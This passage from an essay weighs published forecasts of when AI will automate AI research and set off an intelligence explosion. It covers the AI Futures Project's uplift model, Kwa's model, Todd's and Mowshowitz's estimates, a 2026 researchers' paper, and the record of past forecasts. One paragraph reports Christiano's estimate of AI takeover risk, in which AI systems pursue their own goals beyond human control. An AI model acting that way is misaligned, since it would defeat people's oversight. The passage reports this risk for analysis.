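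If Erdil is right about how an intelligence explosion would start, the chance of one starting in a given year need not fall after 2032. That chance would depend on how many chips the world had and how much ordinary work AI could do, and both would keep rising after the scale-up. A software-only explosion could become less likely each year while one involving the whole economy became more likely, and the annual chance might peak in the late 2030s or the 2040s.

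## What forecasters expect

Most people who publish detailed AI forecasts expect AI to take over AI research much sooner than Erdil does, and by November 2026 several thought this would probably happen in 2027. They estimate when AI will be able to do particular jobs, and rarely forecast an intelligence explosion directly. Whether one follows depends on how strongly AI improvements speed up further improvements by then.

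The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most influential, uses three milestones:

- An **automated coder** exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
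- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Even with an automated coder, people might still have to choose what to research, so its arrival would be weaker evidence of a coming explosion than that of a superhuman AI researcher.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The group's model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when a leading company will have that much. At first the group inferred the requirement from METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The group gives coding uplift the most weight.

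A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

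The forecast date for the automated coder does not depend much on how much AI speeds up programmers today. If AI made them only 1.2 times as fast, the automated coder would arrive about a year later. The growth of this speedup matters more, since a doubling time of ten months would postpone the date to early 2030. Evidence on the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of the speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The group accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that the trend would still be fast unless the exaggeration had also grown.

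The full model includes growth in compute and in the human workforce. Growth in both slows in later years, and 80,000 Hours describes the projected slowdown in compute as gradual. Automated research, by contrast, speeds up algorithmic progress. The group has also added the time companies need to retrain models with new methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model leaves out any help from AI in designing or producing chips, and it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with algorithms.

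METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move their forecasts much earlier. On 10 November, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

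Lifland and colleagues reasoned that if AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, reality was five months ahead of the scenario they had published in 2025. But if the acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range, reality could easily be behind the scenario. They also warned that they had published this analysis quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

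### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

Kwa thought an earlier version of the AI Futures model was far too sensitive to one assumption. In a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, he says that its forecast date for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. He doubted that anyone could define the time horizon well enough to settle this and suggested using uplift instead. The AI Futures Project has since made uplift its preferred method, partly for the same reason.

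Kwa's model treats coding and research judgment as a single skill, so he regards it as a forecast of when AI will take over research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. His date falls at the end of the period from 2028 to 2032, when Todd expects growth in resources to slow. A sharp slowdown in 2028 would affect four years of Kwa's projection but would not affect a forecast that AI takes over research in 2027. Kwa made his estimate nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, so he might well choose an earlier date now.

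### Todd, Christiano and Mowshowitz

In October 2026, Todd gave rough probabilities for three outcomes, assuming no major pause. He put 40% on AI having transformative effects in the next few years, and 30% on progress starting to slow around 2029 but such AI still arriving before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including decades in which AI can't do long, ill-defined work. Todd adds that his estimates can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

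Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is more alarmed. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. By a takeover, he means AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people couldn't stop them. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50%.

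An intelligence explosion need not lead to a takeover, which also requires AI systems that want to seize power. Christiano's more relevant prediction is that capabilities will probably improve much faster within the next year or two as AI automates AI research. He says that no quantitative model supports his probabilities and that he knows of no similar past events from which to calculate a rate.

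Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. On 18 November he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance. He is cautious mainly because small errors in estimating an acceleration produce large errors in the date, as Kokotajlo's doubling time also shows.

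Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their tone suggests, since one puts the chance somewhat below a half and the other somewhere above. Both expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to much stronger AI, which would not follow if research were short of compute for experiments.

Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI "as soon as 10 years" away in autumn 2024, and by June 2026 he thought it was only a few years away. Anthropic has forecast what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that unlikely. These companies see unreleased models, but they also raise money based on such expectations.

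### The September 2026 paper

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they think an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less.

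The paper is much more guarded about timing. It reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, which is a date for that capability and not for an explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the paper treats an explosion as far from certain. The paper names several things that could prevent many of the scenarios it describes, including limited compute, diminishing returns, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs.

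Forecasters' evidence includes Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The share can't keep rising by five percentage points a month for long, because it would reach about 100% in another 15 months. The remaining work is also likely to be harder, since companies hand over the easiest tasks first.

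The paper supports the claims that an explosion is a serious possibility and that people with access to the leading companies think so. It provides little support for predicting a particular year.

### Surveys and the record of past forecasts

Broader groups of experts have generally expected slower progress, but most of the surveys are out of date. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the same question had produced a date of 2060. About half of those asked thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. The survey predates reasoning models, and its milestone is much more demanding than automating AI research.

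METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a pilot study of how automated research would affect the pace of AI progress. At the time, METR thought AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. Thirteen months later, the extrapolations in the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others pointed to this happening in less than two years.

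Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on other kinds of questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Two earlier models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, show where such errors can come from. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander as saying that both were close on how much companies would spend and how much compute each dollar would buy. But Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 4, while 200% multiplies it by 243.

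That mistake matters for the argument that an explosion becomes less likely after the scale-up. The ceiling on chips is the best-supported part of the argument, and the older models predicted chips well. It is much less certain how fast algorithms will improve once compute growth slows, and these forecasters got that kind of quantity badly wrong.

Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In mid-2026 the group thought AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario's pace, but in November it judged that contribution to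 be five months ahead. Research can't have changed that much in so short a time, so part of the shift must reflect how poorly anyone could measure the contribution before.

Forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin says opinion shifted back toward earlier dates as he was finishing an episode on why people expected AGI later.

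Ryan Greenblatt also had to revise his expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In his update for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt writes that one generation of coding models was well above his expectations, and that the next exceeded them again even after he had adjusted them. This suggests that he was underestimating the trend, not just misjudging one model.

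### Whether the annual chance falls after the scale-up

If an explosion becomes less likely after the scale-up, the annual chance should be higher in the next few years than in the early 2030s. Few forecasters publish annual chances, but their cumulative forecasts imply rough averages. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reports that the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thinks this is too confident and uses 60% and 80% instead. His figures imply that if there is no automated coder by January 2030, there is a 50% chance of one in the next five years (20 of the remaining 40 percentage points), or about 13% a year.

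The table gives the results for three forecasters. Todd does not say exactly when his fast outcome ends, so the table shows two possible dates. The last row uses a forecast of a 25% chance by about mid-2028 and a 50% chance by early 2031, from a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast | Event | Average annual chance, earlier years | Average annual chance, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
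| Model with Halstead's settings | Automated coder | 29% (mid-2026 to 2029) | Nearly 20% (2030 to 2034) |
| Halstead's own view | Automated coder | 23% (mid-2026 to 2029) | 13% (2030 to 2034) |
| Todd, fast outcome ends in 2029 | Transformative AI | 15% (to 2029) | 11% (2030 to 2035) |
| Todd, fast outcome ends in 2030 | Transformative AI | 11% (to 2030) | 13% (2031 to 2035) |
| Forum comment, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 12% (to mid-2028) | 14% (mid-2028 to early 2031) |

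Halstead's figures show the expected fall, though an annual chance of 13% is still high. Todd argues that the annual chance will decrease substantially, but surprisingly, moving the cutoff by one year removes the fall from Todd's figures. The forum forecast rises slightly, but it ends in early 2031, before much of the slowdown would have taken effect.

The fall in Halstead's figures results partly from the model's assumptions. In an exchange with readers on its blog, the AI Futures Project attributes its forecasts' long tail of late dates to the mathematical structure of the distribution and to slower growth in compute and human labour in later years. The modellers assumed that slowdown, so their model can help estimate how large its effect might be but can't be used to confirm that it will happen.

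The annual chance can also fall without any slowdown, just because forecasters don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose automating AI research is equally likely to be easy, with a 40% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 5% chance. The chance in the first year is 22.5%. If three years pass without success while resources keep growing at the same rate, the hard case becomes about 80% likely and the annual chance falls to 12%.

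A better test would be to run the same model with and without slower growth in compute and labour after 2028, and compare the annual chances. Only the difference between the runs would measure the effect of the scale-up ending.

In the November forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. That would probably be before chip growth begins to slow, so the ceiling would matter mainly if the forecasts are wrong.

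### How far the forecasts share evidence

Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. METR describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures model. Todd relies on the AI Futures Project for his projection of compute and counts it among the forecasters with the best track records. Kokotajlo chose his doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. The forum commenter described his views by how close they were to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then changed his mind about which of the two he was closer to.

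Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since he guessed the parameters before seeing the results. But he chose all the parameters himself, and all three methods then use the same projections of compute and research. If growth in compute slows earlier than the group expects, all three dates will be too early.

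The forecasters also know one another well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of non-profit organisations and notes that Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. Most people in that circle think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away. Of the new evidence, METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic contributed most to the circle's recent alarm.

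When several forecasters respond to the same report, counting each response as separate evidence can make a reader overconfident. Suppose a reader gives an event a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and one report is strong enough to double the odds. The chance rises to 40%. If five forecasters then say the report changed their minds, and the reader mistakenly counts each statement as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 32 times their starting value and the chance reaches 91%.

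Naam's data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI falling further behind the 2025 scenario. The data provide a way to check the November forecasts without relying on METR's redacted evidence, but they measure how often agents finish tasks, not how much faster research goes.
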